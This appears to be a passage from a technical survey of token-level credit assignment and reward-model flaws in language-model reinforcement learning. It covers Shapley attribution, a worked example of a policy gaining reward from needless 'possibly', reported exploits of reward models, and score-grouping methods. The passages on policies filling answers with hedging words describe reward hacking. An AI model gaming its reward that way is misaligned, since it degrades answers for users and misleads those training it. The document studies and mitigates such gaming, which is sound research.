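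Shapley rewards can still be useful despite the theorem. It covers every model that could have produced an attribution, whereas a training run uses one reward model, and *SCAR*'s policies did improve. But neither the fixed total nor the fairness axioms behind Shapley values guarantee that better words get more credit, so developers would have to test this on their own reward model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the question of interest directly by running the model many times. If the output never changes faster than the feature, five random trials have at least a 92 percent chance of detecting whether a 5 percent change in a single feature can change the output by 1 percent. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 trials. In text, a developer could replace a word with real alternatives and score the results. Testing four alternatives at each position of a 500-token answer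 would take 2,000 extra scores, and more if the policy also had to rewrite what followed.

### A faithful attribution of a flawed score

Suppose a reward model's score is

R = Q + 0.5H,

where Q measures the real quality of an answer and H is the number of times it contains "possibly". A perfectly faithful attribution gives each "possibly" exactly half a point. The total is fixed, rewording the rest of the answer does not move this credit, and idle words get nothing. Yet the policy still gains half a point for each unnecessary "possibly". The attribution may even help it learn the habit sooner, because the reward arrives at the word responsible.

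Current reward models have many such flaws. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs. When the attack removed words of caution, one model preferred the good answer in only 21.4 percent of pairs. A faithful attribution of that model's score would often penalize "probably" in an answer that was right to be uncertain.

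### Grouping scores into levels

Some of these flaws are differences in score between equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. One of its prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. A leading reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, at −18.8, above Farah.

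Ordinary accuracy figures combine two abilities. Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other. A model can rank every better answer above every worse one and still have a specificity of zero at ε = 0 if it never gives two equally good answers the same score. When training optimizes score differences, the policy can learn whatever causes the differences between equally good answers.

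They address this by grouping the scores into levels. For each answer, they run the reward model four times while randomly switching off 2 percent of its internal units, and use the spread of the scores to measure uncertainty. They then estimate, for each pair of answers, the probability that their scores differ by less than a threshold Δ. Answers share a level only if this probability is high enough for every pair in the level. They assign whole-number rewards to the levels in order of average score.

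To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models from preferences that were 80 percent about following instructions and 20 percent about using hedging words. Training on the raw scores improved the policy at first, but its correctness later fell as it filled its answers with words like "possibly". With grouped scores, it hedged less and kept most of its correctness. They also trained policies with four existing reward models and two strengths of the KL penalty, and tested them on three benchmarks. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. All these runs trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

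Grouping slowed training by about 15 percent and can hide real differences in quality. For one reward model, specificity rose from 41.4 to 78.5 percent, while discriminative ability fell from 97.0 to 82.6. GRPO makes no update when every answer in a group gets the same level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends graded scores for this reason, but warns that they give a policy more ways to raise its reward without getting more answers right.

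Grouping could make attribution gaming worse if the method then divides the grouped score among the tokens. In the two-token example, suppose the scores of 1.0 and 0.8 both become 1. The reward-to-go is then 0.30 for the better closing token and 0.90 for the worse one, a wider gap than the original 0.30 and 0.72, because the better answer no longer scores higher. DATC would avoid this, because equal grouped scores give both answers an advantage of zero. It would still have to take its gradients from the raw score, because the grouped score changes in steps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Viswanathan and colleagues tested grouping only with undivided rewards, so it is unknown how well this combination would train.

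### Which methods have which properties

The table omits stability under rewording because none of these methods has a proven bound for it. "Optional" means the developer can choose how much of the score to divide.

| Property | ABC | SHAP and LIME, Koo and colleagues | *SCAR* | RED | P2T | Grad2Reward | DATC | CSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of rewards or weights | Yes | Yes, if the undivided part arrives once | Yes | Yes, apart from the prompt's score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
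| Part of the score stays undivided | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later text cannot move earlier credit | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only through rescaling |
| Sign and mean of the advantage preserved | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cap on each token's weight | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No credit for idle tokens | No | No | Yes, with exact values | Yes, if the running score stays the same | Only in the later version | No | No | No |
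| No artificial or incomplete comparison texts | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Frozen model separate from the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
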